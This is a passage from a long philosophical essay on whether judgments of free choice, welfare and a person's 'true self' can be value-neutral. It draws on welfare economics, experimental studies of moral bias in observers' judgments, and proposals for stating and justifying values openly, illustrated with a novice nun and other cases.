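Infante and colleagues count Bernheim and Rangel among the purifiers because Bernheim and Rangel also discard choices that people made in poor conditions. But Bernheim says their framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice, not well-being or underlying objectives. Under that definition, an economist doesn't need to find a hidden preference behind Nora's choices, and can leave any conflict between those choices unresolved.

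Bernheim and Rangel still discard some choices because they think a person can misunderstand her options, though they don't count what she chooses given that understanding as a mistake. Thoma's example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because she thinks they contain meat. She is rejecting a meat pie that was never on offer, much as the woman who longs for her sweetheart wants a marriage she can't have. This justifies discarding choices based on factual errors, but it gives the dietician no reason to discard a choice made by someone who knew exactly what she was eating.

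Thoma thinks this version survives Sugden's criticism but the others mostly don't. The claim that people already have consistent preferences in their heads is psychologically implausible. If economists instead mean the preferences that people *would* have under better conditions, those may have little to do with what people care about now, just as a hiker who knew every path would not want the map that a lost hiker needs. Thoma would rather start from people's more basic concerns, such as a liking for sweet things. Bernheim has also accepted that people form many of their preferences from such concerns when they make a choice.

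The drawback of this defence is that "welfare" in Bernheim's sense no longer means what most readers take it to mean. An economist may report that neither fruit nor cake is better for Nora and mean only that she chooses between them inconsistently. Her doctor, knowing her blood sugar, could agree with the report and still tell her to eat the fruit.

### How easy are the values to find?

Bernheim and Rangel want economists to state which choices they discard and why. This comes close to what Philippe Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), calls weak neutrality, the view that economists may make value judgments because these are few, easy to find and separable from the rest of their work. Stronger views hold that economists should make no value judgments, or that everything they do involves them. Mongin rejects all three views. He thinks that some economic statements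 are purely factual, but that the value judgments in the others are more numerous and harder to isolate than most economists suppose.

Mongin asks whether a statement contains an evaluative term and whether the economist sincerely asserts it. The second question matters because an economist who reports what follows from somebody else's standard may not be giving their own opinion, just as an actor reciting Hamlet's lines isn't. The first question is often harder to answer. Mongin expects economists to agree that "the more equal the income distribution, the more just it is" is a value judgment, but to disagree about whether it is a value judgment to say that people with less than five dollars a day live in poverty.

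"Nora didn't see the fruit" is clearly factual. "Nora made her choice in a suspect situation" is more like the sentence about poverty, because it may include a value judgment. It could mean only that a cake stand blocked her view, or it could also mean that a sensible person would have thought about her health. Bernheim and Rangel's method requires the economist to list the situations she discards, so a critic can examine them. But she could fill in the list honestly without noticing that she had looked for mistakes only among people who chose cake.

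### Valuing the menu instead of the meal

Sugden's own solution is to rank only sets of options, not individual options such as fruit and cake. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, as Thoma explains, he counts a person as better off whenever she keeps all her options and gains at least one more. By this standard, if a cafeteria that sells fruit adds cake, Nora is better off, whichever she eats and wherever the cafeteria puts them. If the cafeteria then replaces the cake with yoghurt, Sugden's criterion does not determine whether she is better or worse off, since she has gained one option and lost another.

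The dietician and the baker could both apply this rule and get the same answer, because it depends only on whether any option has been removed from the menu. The dietician might still refuse to call the change an improvement, perhaps because she is thinking of a customer who eats well as long as there is no cake in the building. Bernheim and Rangel, loosely following a real experiment, describe a man who chooses strawberry jam when only one other flavour is available but takes nothing when there are thirty. By Sugden's criterion, the extra flavours made him better off.

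Sugden can accept this because he doesn't equate having more opportunity with being happier or healthier. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he holds that opportunity comes before welfare, given his book's contractarian approach. A contractarian tries to show each citizen that an arrangement is in her own interest, instead of advising a planner about what would be good for her. This requires the value judgment that what matters between citizens is the range of things each can do, whatever she later makes of it. That judgment is neutral about whether anyone should choose cake, but it conflicts with the view that a community should help its members to resist temptation.

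Sugden's criterion may also be biased against the novice. The economist Christian Schubert objected that some people want to develop themselves by closing off their own future options, and that the criterion doesn't treat this as legitimate. Sugden replies in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that his account of a "responsible agent" leaves room for self-development, and that fewer people want to constrain themselves than Schubert suggests. He may be right that there are fewer, but a nun who takes a lifelong vow is one of them.

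Suppose one country lets her make the vow legally binding and another lets her leave whenever she likes. When she takes the vow at twenty, she can bind herself for good only in the first country, and at fifty she can leave only in the second. Neither law gives her every option the other does at both ages, so the criterion can't rank the two laws over her whole life. The secular observer will want to count the options she has at fifty, while the believer will say she already used them when she took the vow.

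## Do observers read their own values into other people's choices?

The believer and the secular observer are invented, and they may be more partisan than real people. Psychologists and economists have tested how real observers judge other people's choices. In most of the experiments, everyone reads the same short description of a stranger and then judges which of his wishes are really his, or whether he was forced, so any disagreement can't come from having been told different facts.

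### Finding the true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied the idea of a "true self", which resembles the "real" self that worried Berlin. In their first experiment, 130 people read about strangers who had changed. Some changes were moral, such as a deadbeat father reforming or a good father becoming a deadbeat. Others were morally neutral, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. The readers said whether each change came from the man's true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), from his "surface self" (things he had learned from society or others), or from neither. Maslow made a similar distinction between inborn nature and culture. The readers were more likely to attribute changes for the better to the true self.

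The second experiment compared 201 liberals and conservatives. Some strangers had changed in a direction that liberals tend to favour, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment, and others in a direction that conservatives tend to favour, such as from atheism to religion. Each group saw more of the stranger's true self in the changes that matched its own politics.

In the third experiment in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), readers judged whether a man's belief was part of his true self when it conflicted with his feelings. In one version, he feels a strong distaste for gay people, but when he thinks it over he finds homosexuality perfectly acceptable. In the other, he wants to sleep with men, but when he thinks it over he concludes that this is wrong. Liberals tended to say that the accepting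 belief was part of his true self and that the disapproving one was not, while conservatives tended to say the opposite.

Frankfurt's test would treat the two men alike, because each has a considered view that opposes an urge. So would a romantic who thinks our urges show who we really are. The readers followed neither rule consistently. An earlier study, from 2009, found something similar. It described a man called Jim who believes in racial discrimination but sometimes feels a pull towards treating people equally, gives in to it, and wishes he didn't. People tended to say that Jim valued equality. When Jim instead believed in equality but felt a pull towards discrimination, they tended to say he did *not* value discrimination. If a nun sometimes longs to leave but wishes the longing would stop, a secular observer who reasoned this way could conclude that she values her independence.

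### The replication

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans recruited online. They left out the third partly because it touched on religion, which they thought was a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States. Reviewers approved their plan before they collected any data, so they couldn't choose their analysis based on the results.

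Lee and Feldman replicated the first result. On average, people attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the stranger's true self, compared with 2.14 of four bad changes and 1.46 of four neutral ones. The effect size, measured by partial eta squared, was 0.20, about half the original 0.39. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's answers associated with one factor (here, whether the change was good, bad or neutral), after excluding variation explained by other factors. Lee and Feldman had expected the original figure to be too high, but the two figures may not be fully comparable, because the published details suggest that the two teams used different forms of the statistical test. When Lee and Feldman compared only the good changes with the bad ones, the effect on the same question was roughly as large as the original.

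The averages also hide some oddities. People put more than half of the bad changes down to the true self, so they didn't think that everyone is good underneath. With one character, a boss, the result went the other way: 59 percent put a change for the worse down to the boss's true self, and only 44 percent did so for a change for the better. Perhaps people suspect that a boss who turns kind has a reason for it. (When the same people rated on a scale how far the boss was now being true to himself, the kinder boss came out slightly ahead.)

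The political effect was much stronger in the replication than in the original study, with a partial eta squared of 0.35 instead of 0.04. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 on average and the conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63, respectively. American politics may have become more divided between the two studies, but the replication also used different recruits and a different rating scale, so we can't tell why the effect grew.

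The two groups disagreed mostly about the conservative changes, where they were 1.74 points apart, compared with 0.54 on the liberal ones. That may be because the "liberal" changes included a greedy person becoming generous and someone ceasing to vandalise abortion clinics, and plenty of conservatives approve of both. Even on the conservative changes, the liberals' average was close to the middle of the scale, so their politics influenced their answers but didn't determine them.

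Lee and Feldman also added questions of their own, including how well each change fitted social norms. Participants saw slightly more of the true self in changes that fitted (most correlations were between 0.07 and 0.30), which is a little surprising if being true to yourself means going your own way. This result also leaves open whether some participants were judging by their own values or by what they thought society approves of. When asked directly, participants rated the goodness of their own true self at 82.8 out of 100 and the average person's at 71.8.

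A reviewer, whose comments appear with Chambers (2025), *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, objected that Lee and Feldman should have rerun the analysis without people who admitted to not taking the survey seriously. They then did so, and it made no difference. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Value Judgments and the True Self*, lists only this replication and counts it as a success, but an atlas can't include unpublished failures. According to Lee and Feldman, an earlier study with a similar design found belief in a good true self in several cultures and even among misanthropes. Critics have still questioned how widely the idea applies, as Strohminger acknowledges in her reply to them, *A friendly desultory philippic*.

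A more serious limitation is that the stories were so short. Some participants complained that nobody had told them *why* the stranger changed. A reader who knows only that an atheist became religious has to rely on her beliefs about what people are like. If she believes that God made everyone to seek him, she may expect a convert to have found his true self. Her answer would then come from a belief about human nature rather than from her approval of the change, though the two are hard to separate in a believer.

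### Blaming the company he keeps

In *When do circumstances excuse?* (2018), Cullen gave readers a more detailed story. Mark is a Christian who is attracted to men, believes homosexuality is wrong and has vowed to stay celibate. After a bad fight with his father, he shares a bottle of wine with his friend Bill, and they have sex. The readers rated eight explanations. Four were about Mark himself, such as that he is gay, and four were about his circumstances, such as the influence of his new friends.

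Cullen recruited 403 adults online and analysed the answers of the 364 who had understood the story. The more readers disapproved of homosexuality, the more they favoured explanations based on circumstances. The correlation was 0.45, so attitudes accounted for about a fifth of the variation in these ratings. In much the same way, the secular observer attributes the novice's vocation to the priest's influence, and the believer would attribute her departure to her old school friends if she left the convent after a weekend with them.

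Cullen ran another experiment to test whether disapproving readers chose their explanations simply because they believed that sexual behaviour depends more on a person's surroundings. He varied what readers believed about how far Mark's behaviour depended on his situation, but these beliefs played no clear part in which explanations Americans or Indians preferred. In further studies, people's moral attitudes also predicted how they explained a woman's abortion and a person's conversion to Islam. Both liberals and conservatives played down a person's own agency when explaining why he supported the other side.

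These studies measured people's existing attitudes, so something else associated with disapproval, such as age or religion, might explain part of the result. Readers of Mark's story were also not asked whether he acted freely. But an observer who attributes a choice to wine and bad company has already accepted part of the case for calling it unfree.

### Was the captain forced?

Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, asked about force directly. They stopped 52 people in a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, and gave each of them one of two stories. In both, a ship's captain is caught in a storm, and his boat will sink unless he makes it lighter. He throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard in one story and throws his wife overboard in the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 4.6 to the statement that he was forced to throw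 the cargo, and 1.9 to the statement that he was forced to throw his wife.

The storm and the danger to the boat are the same in both stories. But a wife differs from cargo in other ways too, and a reader might wonder whether the captain could have looked harder for something else to throw.

The next experiment, with 56 people, kept the act the same. A hospital requires its doctors to follow the orders of the chief of surgery, who orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. In one version the doctor dislikes the patient and doesn't want her cured, but knows that the drug will cure her. In the other the doctor likes the patient and knows that the drug will kill her. The doctor prescribes it in both. People agreed more that the hospital's rules forced the doctor to prescribe the drug when the patient recovered (4.9) than when the patient died (2.9). A third experiment asked another 60 people whether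 the doctor "did not really have the option" of refusing, and the averages were 5.5 when the patient recovered and 2.9 when the patient died.

Phillips and Knobe suggest that people call an act forced when every other option seems closed, and that an option can seem closed because it would be wrong. People therefore see the doctor as forced to prescribe a drug that would cure her patient, since refusing would be wrong, but not one that would kill the patient, since refusing would be right. On this account, ordinary speakers agree with Olsaretti, who wanted the moral character of the options to count, rather than with Colburn, who left it out.

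Readers may instead have assumed that the two doctors faced different consequences. A doctor who refuses to poison a patient can expect the hospital to back her, whereas one who withholds a cure out of spite can expect to lose her job. If readers assumed this, moral judgment need not have affected their idea of force. Phillips and Knobe could have tested this explanation by adding that the hospital dismisses anyone who disobeys, whatever the reason, and that no court will help the doctor.

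The samples were also small and came from a single mall. More importantly for our two observers, hardly anyone approves of a man drowning his wife, so the experiments can't show whether people with opposed moral views reach opposed verdicts about the same act. They show only that judgments of force change with the morality of the act. Opposed verdicts seem a likely consequence, and one could test for them by giving the novice's story to churchgoers and atheists.

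### Taking options away

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants decided which options others would have. The options were payments at different dates, such as less money sooner or more money later. The participants in charge could offer advice, but they often removed the impatient options instead, believing that the choosers would benefit.

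Their working paper, *Projective Paternalism* (2019), sets out three possible motives. A person might act as a well-informed planner would, removing only the options that economists have reason to think people choose by mistake. She might know that she takes the early money herself, wish she could resist it, and want to spare others the same temptation. Or she might think people ought to be patient and want others to live up to her own ideal. The third motive explained the results best.

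People removed impatient options even when all the payments lay in the future. Economists are usually suspicious of an impatient choice when the money is available now, because it may tempt the chooser into something she will regret. Nobody can immediately take money that won't arrive for weeks, so someone who still forbids the earlier payment seems to object to impatience itself.

The experiment doesn't show that people with different ideals would remove different options, because nearly everybody approves of patience. Choices about money also differ from choices about how to live. But Ambuehl and colleagues found that people's behaviour in the laboratory predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported, so the behaviour isn't confined to small-stakes games. The people in charge also sincerely believed they were helping, as may a father who hides his daughter's application to the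 convent.

### Doctors' values

Doctors who assess a patient's capacity have a legal test to apply, which might limit the influence of their own values. In *Physicians’ personal values in determining medical decision-making capacity*, Hermann, Trachsel and Biller-Andorno (2015) surveyed physicians about their values and about whether they set a stricter standard when a patient's decision carries more risk, as Lord Donaldson had recommended. They found that physicians' values were "of some significance" in determining capacity.

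That modest finding concerns the doctors' standards, not their verdicts on patients. A doctor who is stricter about risky decisions may be equally strict with patients whose choices she admires. A survey also can't show that the values came first, since years of assessing patients might change what a doctor cares about. To find out whether doctors give worse assessments when they dislike a patient's choice, researchers could show them a recorded interview in which a patient discusses an operation without saying what she has decided. They would tell half the doctors that she accepted it and the other half that she refused, and compare the assessments.

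Doctors seem to have plenty of room for their own opinions when they assess a patient's capacity to make decisions. In *Better assessment of decision-making capacity*, a report from the Swiss research funder SNSF, Trachsel says that most physicians use their own rules of thumb and few know that guidelines exist. But an overwhelming majority of those interviewed wanted tools for assessing capacity, which we wouldn't expect if they were determined to get their own way.

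### A mistake, or what the words mean?

A neutral definition of free choice may still be possible despite these experiments, because the researchers didn't give participants a definition of "forced", and their account of the true self was too vague to be much help. Similarly, if football referees give more penalties to the home side, we still think a penalty can be defined, and we look for better referees or let them watch a replay.

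Knobe, in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, distinguishes two ways of explaining such results. The first is that the abilities we use to understand other people involve no moral judgment, but something else, such as a wish to blame a wrongdoer, interferes with them. In that case, the readers who said that the captain wasn't forced to drown his wife made a mistake, perhaps because "forced" sounded too much like an excuse. The second is that moral judgment is part of how those abilities normally work, in which case the readers used the word correctly.

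Phillips and Knobe lean towards the second reading for freedom, and Knobe has said something similar about the true self. His example, in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), is Mark Pierpont, a real man who struggled with his attraction to men for religious reasons. According to Knobe, asking which side is the real Pierpont involves judging "what sorts of lives are really worth living". "Weed" works in much the same way. Two neighbours can agree on everything about a dandelion, including its Latin name, and still disagree about whether it is a weed, because one of them likes dandelions. Neither has made a mistake about the plant. (Noah Millman, whom The Dish also quotes, thinks that the real Pierpont is the man in conflict, who has both the desire and the wish to suppress it. If so, people who pick a side have misunderstood him, whatever their values.)

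Which reading is right affects how we should judge the definitions that philosophers propose. Steiner's definition of freedom looked inadequate because it implies that the robber's victim is free to refuse. If our sense that the victim was forced rests partly on a moral judgment about robbers, a definition that leaves morality out will conflict with it. That conflict would follow from the definition's neutrality and wouldn't show that Steiner made a mistake. But he would then be replacing the everyday word, much as a botanist replaces "weeds" with a list of species. If the everyday word has no moral content and people merely misapply it, a good neutral definition could capture what they meant all along.

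We could show people both of the captain's stories at once to get some evidence of whether their differing verdicts are a mistake. Somebody who has made a mistake will often correct it when she compares the cases, as she might if she noticed that she had marked the same essay differently under two names. If she still says on reflection that the captain was more forced to throw the cargo, and explains that he should never have considered throwing his wife, she is probably using "forced" in a moral sense on purpose. The answer may vary by word. For example, people might stand by their verdicts about the true self but take back the ones about force.

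Assessors of capacity have to apply the legal test, so the everyday meaning of the word hardly matters. A doctor who rates a patient's capacity lower merely because the patient refuses an operation has made a mistake by that test, even if most members of the public would agree with the doctor.

A different experiment would test the definitions. Researchers could give the novice's story to several hundred believers and secular people, then ask half of each group whether she chose freely and the other half to apply a definition, such as Steiner's or Olsaretti's. If believers and secular people agreed more when using the definition, it would have removed some of the influence of their values, whatever "freely" means in everyday speech. If they disagreed just as much, the researchers could ask which words in the definition they had read differently, and "acceptable" would probably come up often.

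## If some values must enter, can they be stated openly and justified to the people judged?

A theorist who needs a word like "acceptable" can at least say what she counts as acceptable and why. Kohn would have minded Maslow's values less if Maslow had not presented them as facts, and Khader says openly that her definition relies on a view of what is good for people. But openness alone may not satisfy the person whose choice is being judged. A disabled patient whose request for assisted dying fails Braun's 2026 test can see that it fails because of Braun's view of what the state owes her. She may still think she is asking voluntarily and want to know why Braun's view should count for more than hers.

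### Who has to give a reason?

In *Neutrality in Political Science* (1967), the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that anyone who accepts a theory of how societies work has already accepted a reason to prefer some societies to others. One of his examples is the sociologist S. M. Lipset, who thought class conflict never goes away. On Lipset's theory, either a society is so divided that only force holds it together, or it is peaceful because the poor are too badly organised to press their claims, or its classes pursue their conflict through elections. A reader who believes these are the only options will find it hard not to prefer elections. Taylor says such a theory has a built-in "value slope", because the differences it describes matter to obvious human wants and needs.

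Taylor allows two ways of resisting the slope. Someone can *override* the preference for peace by saying, for example, that great art comes only from violent societies, which still means accepting that peace is otherwise better. Or they can *undermine* the preference by arguing that peaceful societies stagnate and collapse. They then also have to change the theory, because if they are right, Lipset has left out an important cause.

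Taylor thinks it makes no sense to accept the whole theory and then call violence better simply because it is violence. We wouldn't understand this as a judgment about what is good. He compares it to opposing wider medical care because too many people would wear white. We would suspect that the speaker just disliked doctors. So a theory of this kind affects who has to give a reason, though it doesn't prove that certain values are right.

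The same argument applies to Maslow's theory of needs. Suppose he was right that people who can't direct their own lives become ill or miserable. The secular observer then has a reason to think the convent is bad for the novice, and the believer owes him an answer. The believer could say that independence is good but that the novice is sacrificing it for God. Or he could deny that independence is a need. That would turn part of the dispute about values into one about facts, which researchers could investigate by comparing women who have been nuns for twenty years with similar women outside the convent. If the nuns were just as healthy and cheerful, Maslow's theory would need some revision.

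However, the burden falls on whoever disagrees with the theory, and this theory is Maslow's. If a theologian had written it and put a need for God at the base of the hierarchy, the secular observer would have to explain himself. Taylor could reply that a theory can shift the burden only if it fits the facts. He expects a serious mistake about needs to show up in how people behave. For instance, if people were happier being told what to do, democracies would be less stable than Lipset thought. But he admits that a political theory could survive a mistake about a need that has little effect on politics. A need that leads one woman in a thousand to enter a convent might also have little effect on a general theory of motivation, so the novice could still have to explain herself, however real her need was.

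Even a correct theory of needs wouldn't settle whether she chose freely. The convent could be bad for her in some respect without anybody or anything having made her enter it, just as many people smoke knowing that it harms them.

### Putting the values to the people affected

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova discusses claims such as "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". To establish this, a researcher needs both data about commuters and a view of what well-being is. Alexandrova calls it a *mixed claim*, meaning a claim about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one term depends on a value judgment. "People who choose freely live longer" would be another mixed claim.

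An older proposal, which Alexandrova takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to turn mixed claims into conditional ones. The researcher would report only that *if* well-being means being satisfied with one's life, long commutes are associated with lower well-being. This works well in the novice's case. Both observers can accept that she chose freely if a choice is free whenever nobody has made the alternatives impossible, and that she didn't if a free choice requires a secular education.

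Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, defends conditional claims because they make findings harder to misuse. Suppose an economist asks people which class they think they belong to and finds that class predicts saving. If she states in her conclusion that she defined class by people's own answers, a colleague who defines it by occupation is less likely to use the result by mistake. But Holroyd accepts that the economist's values still affect which definition she studies. And a judge who has to decide whether to return the novice's money can't rule that the novice chose freely under one definition of freedom but not under another.

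Alexandrova prefers to keep mixed claims and control the values in them. She points out that nobody can study every definition of well-being, since some traditions identify it with knowledge of God and others with a meditative state. She also thinks scientists learn about values from facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to see secure attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew how institutions harmed orphans.

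She worries about two dangers. *Imposition* happens when researchers use an idea of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. *Inattention* happens when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgment. A Treasury economist in London apparently told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

Alexandrova asks researchers to guard against inattention by stating the values behind their measures and then checking whether the finding holds on all the main views of well-being. If it does, the disagreement about values doesn't affect it, much as the observers' disagreement about convents didn't affect whether a baby's rickets had healed. But some findings hold on only some views. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether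 money made people better off depended on the measure.

In such cases, Alexandrova wants researchers to consult the people concerned. Her example is the British statistics office, which published proposed measures of national well-being between 2010 and 2012 and asked the public what was missing. The final measure included happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and education. Including nearly everything is a sensible way to settle a disagreement about what belongs on a list, but it wouldn't work for the novice, because an official has to record either that she chose freely or that she didn't.

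Alexandrova also proposes organised discussions in which scholars, the researchers, officials and a representative sample of the people affected consider the options and try to agree. She leaves open how many scientists should take part, how the group should decide and how to stop powerful members from dominating it. She admits that such meetings would be expensive and might not achieve much.

Freyenhagen and O'Shea reject neutral tests of capacity and propose that assessors say which values they rely on. Democratic bodies would decide, and regularly review, which evaluative abilities capacity requires. The views of people who have had a mental disorder, and of those who care for them, would get extra weight in these debates, and some members of both groups would sit on the panels that review cases. Former patients could say whether, and when, they would have wanted somebody else to take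 over their decisions. Because psychiatry has a history of abuse, Freyenhagen and O'Shea would also set a very high threshold for treating anyone against their will, even people who lack capacity.

Former patients know things that a judge doesn't. Suppose fifteen out of twenty women who have recovered from anorexia say they are glad that doctors fed them by force. This is evidence in favour of feeding Lucy, the patient who fears gaining weight more than dying. But the women who died can't answer, and those who are still starving may not take part. Lucy could add that treatment changed what these women care about, so of course they approve of it. Freyenhagen and O'Shea promise patients a collective voice and concede that an individual's wishes can't always prevail. The assessors may therefore be able to justify their values to most people who have been in Lucy's position, but not to Lucy.

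The same problem would arise with convents, where a secular observer would want to hear from women who had left and a believer would want to hear from women who had stayed.

### What people would accept after free discussion

Freyenhagen considers an account of autonomy suitable for a liberal society if people "willing to be convinced" by arguments would agree on it after "free and extended discussion", even if not everyone actually agrees. He thinks such people could accept limits on what anyone can autonomously choose. For instance, British law restricts very expensive loans, and the German constitution voids any agreement that restricts the right to form a union. All the main parties support the loan rules, as do people with very different outlooks.

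It isn't clear what this support shows. A voter may want to cap interest rates because she thinks nobody can autonomously accept a ruinous loan, or because she thinks people do so autonomously and need protecting from their own mistakes. Freyenhagen recognises that it is often unclear whether a law rests on autonomy or on some other value. Similarly, the believer and the secular observer might both support a law that lets a nun leave whenever she likes, yet still disagree about whether the nuns who stay are free.

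The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held, roughly, that a norm is valid only if everybody it affects could accept it in a discussion where all of them may speak and only the better argument counts. Raymond Geuss, reconstructing the critical theory of Habermas and the rest of the Frankfurt School, gave a similar role to the people a theory is about. A critic who tells workers that they are deceived about their interests needs their freely given agreement. This requirement would stop the father who claims to speak for his daughter's real self, since he would have to persuade his actual daughter. But he might say that she *would* agree if she could discuss it freely, away from the nuns.

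### Who decides when the discussion is free?

Suppose the two observers stop arguing and hold a meeting to decide which alternatives a woman needs before she can enter a convent freely. They invite novices, sisters, former sisters and parents. A sister who has taken a vow of obedience says, with her superior sitting beside her, that she had every alternative she wanted.

The secular observer says the sister isn't free to say anything else, while the believer says she is as free as any employee sitting next to her boss. Before they can use her answer, they need to agree on how much pressure makes a speaker unfree and how much a speaker has to know to be free. If they held a second meeting to decide this, the sister would have to speak there too, and they would have to decide whether her vow made her unfree at that meeting. A third meeting would have the same problem. If somebody settles the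 matter by announcing the rules, the rules will contain that person's values.

The observers would also have to decide whom to invite. Parents have an interest in the outcome, and so do girls who might one day want to join. The observers can't settle this by a vote, because they would first have to decide who may vote.

A regress like this does less harm if the disagreement shrinks at each step. Holroyd discusses a similar worry about definitions. A sociologist who studies whether religious people have more friends must define "religious" and "friend", and then perhaps the words in those definitions too. Holroyd answers that most definitions are clear enough to work with, and that we don't repeal the laws against theft just because some burglaries still happen. People who disagree about convents may well agree about how to run a meeting. But the sister's vow is a hard case because the observers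 still disagree about what it does to her, however many meetings they hold.

One way to stop is to use only rules that nearly everyone accepts. Nobody may threaten or lie to a speaker, everyone gets a turn, and the superior might agree to leave the room for an hour. Both observers would probably accept these rules, which would deal with the worst kinds of pressure. But they couldn't use them to decide whether the sister is free once the superior has gone. Shared values can also be wrong. Freyenhagen points out that there was once a consensus on views about slavery and women that people now find unreasonable. Slaves and women had little say in forming it, so we can't rely on a consensus until we know that the people it affects were free to object, and whether people are free is the question the observers were trying to avoid.

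Another way is to start with rough rules and improve them through experience. Alexandrova mentions philosophers, inspired by John Dewey, who hold that objective values are those that survive public criticism and "experiments in living". The observers could ask ten sisters aloud whether they had good alternatives, then ask again by secret ballot. If nine say yes aloud and only five on paper, speaking in front of the others probably changed their answers, and the next meeting should begin with the ballot. If nine say yes both times, the secular observer has less reason to blame the superior. The observers are using a discussion to improve the rules of discussion, which is circular, but the circle is harmless, like the gardener's, because either observer could turn out to be wrong.

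The secular observer might respond to nine votes on paper by saying that the vow still influences how the sisters vote. He could be right, since a woman who has obeyed for thirty years may go on obeying in private. He should then say, preferably before the ballot, what result would change his mind. Experience helps less when everyone has spoken sincerely and still disagrees. Even if an honest ballot showed that the sisters find a life without prayer unbearable, the observers would be no closer to agreeing on whether such a life is an acceptable alternative.

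The observers might do better to say what they need the definition for. Freyenhagen's account of autonomy is meant only to decide who receives the full set of liberal rights, not to describe an ideal character. Similarly, the observers could ask when the police may take an adult out of a convent against her wishes. The secular observer may think the novice's schooling distorted her choice and still not want the police to act on such opinions, because the next government may hold them about his own children's schooling. The believer has the same reason to be careful. They could settle for a short list of grounds for intervening, such as drugs or threats of violence, and agree to leave everyone else alone.

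For other purposes the observers might want a stricter definition. If a court wrongly returns the novice's money, she can give it away again next week, but a woman whom the police wrongly remove loses something more serious. So the observers could agree that the novice chose freely enough for the police to leave her where she is, but not freely enough for the convent to keep her inheritance. This is consistent as long as they state both purposes. They must still share some values, including opposition to police raids on convents. Someone who wanted the state to enforce a faith or suppress it would not accept their list.

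Stating a purpose helps less with Maslow's project of inferring people's needs from their choices. A choice that the police should respect may still come from fear, habit or a mistake about what the convent is like, so it may reveal very little about what the chooser needs. To use choices this way, the observers would have to agree on which influences make a choice poor evidence of need, and they don't agree on whether a convent education is one of them.
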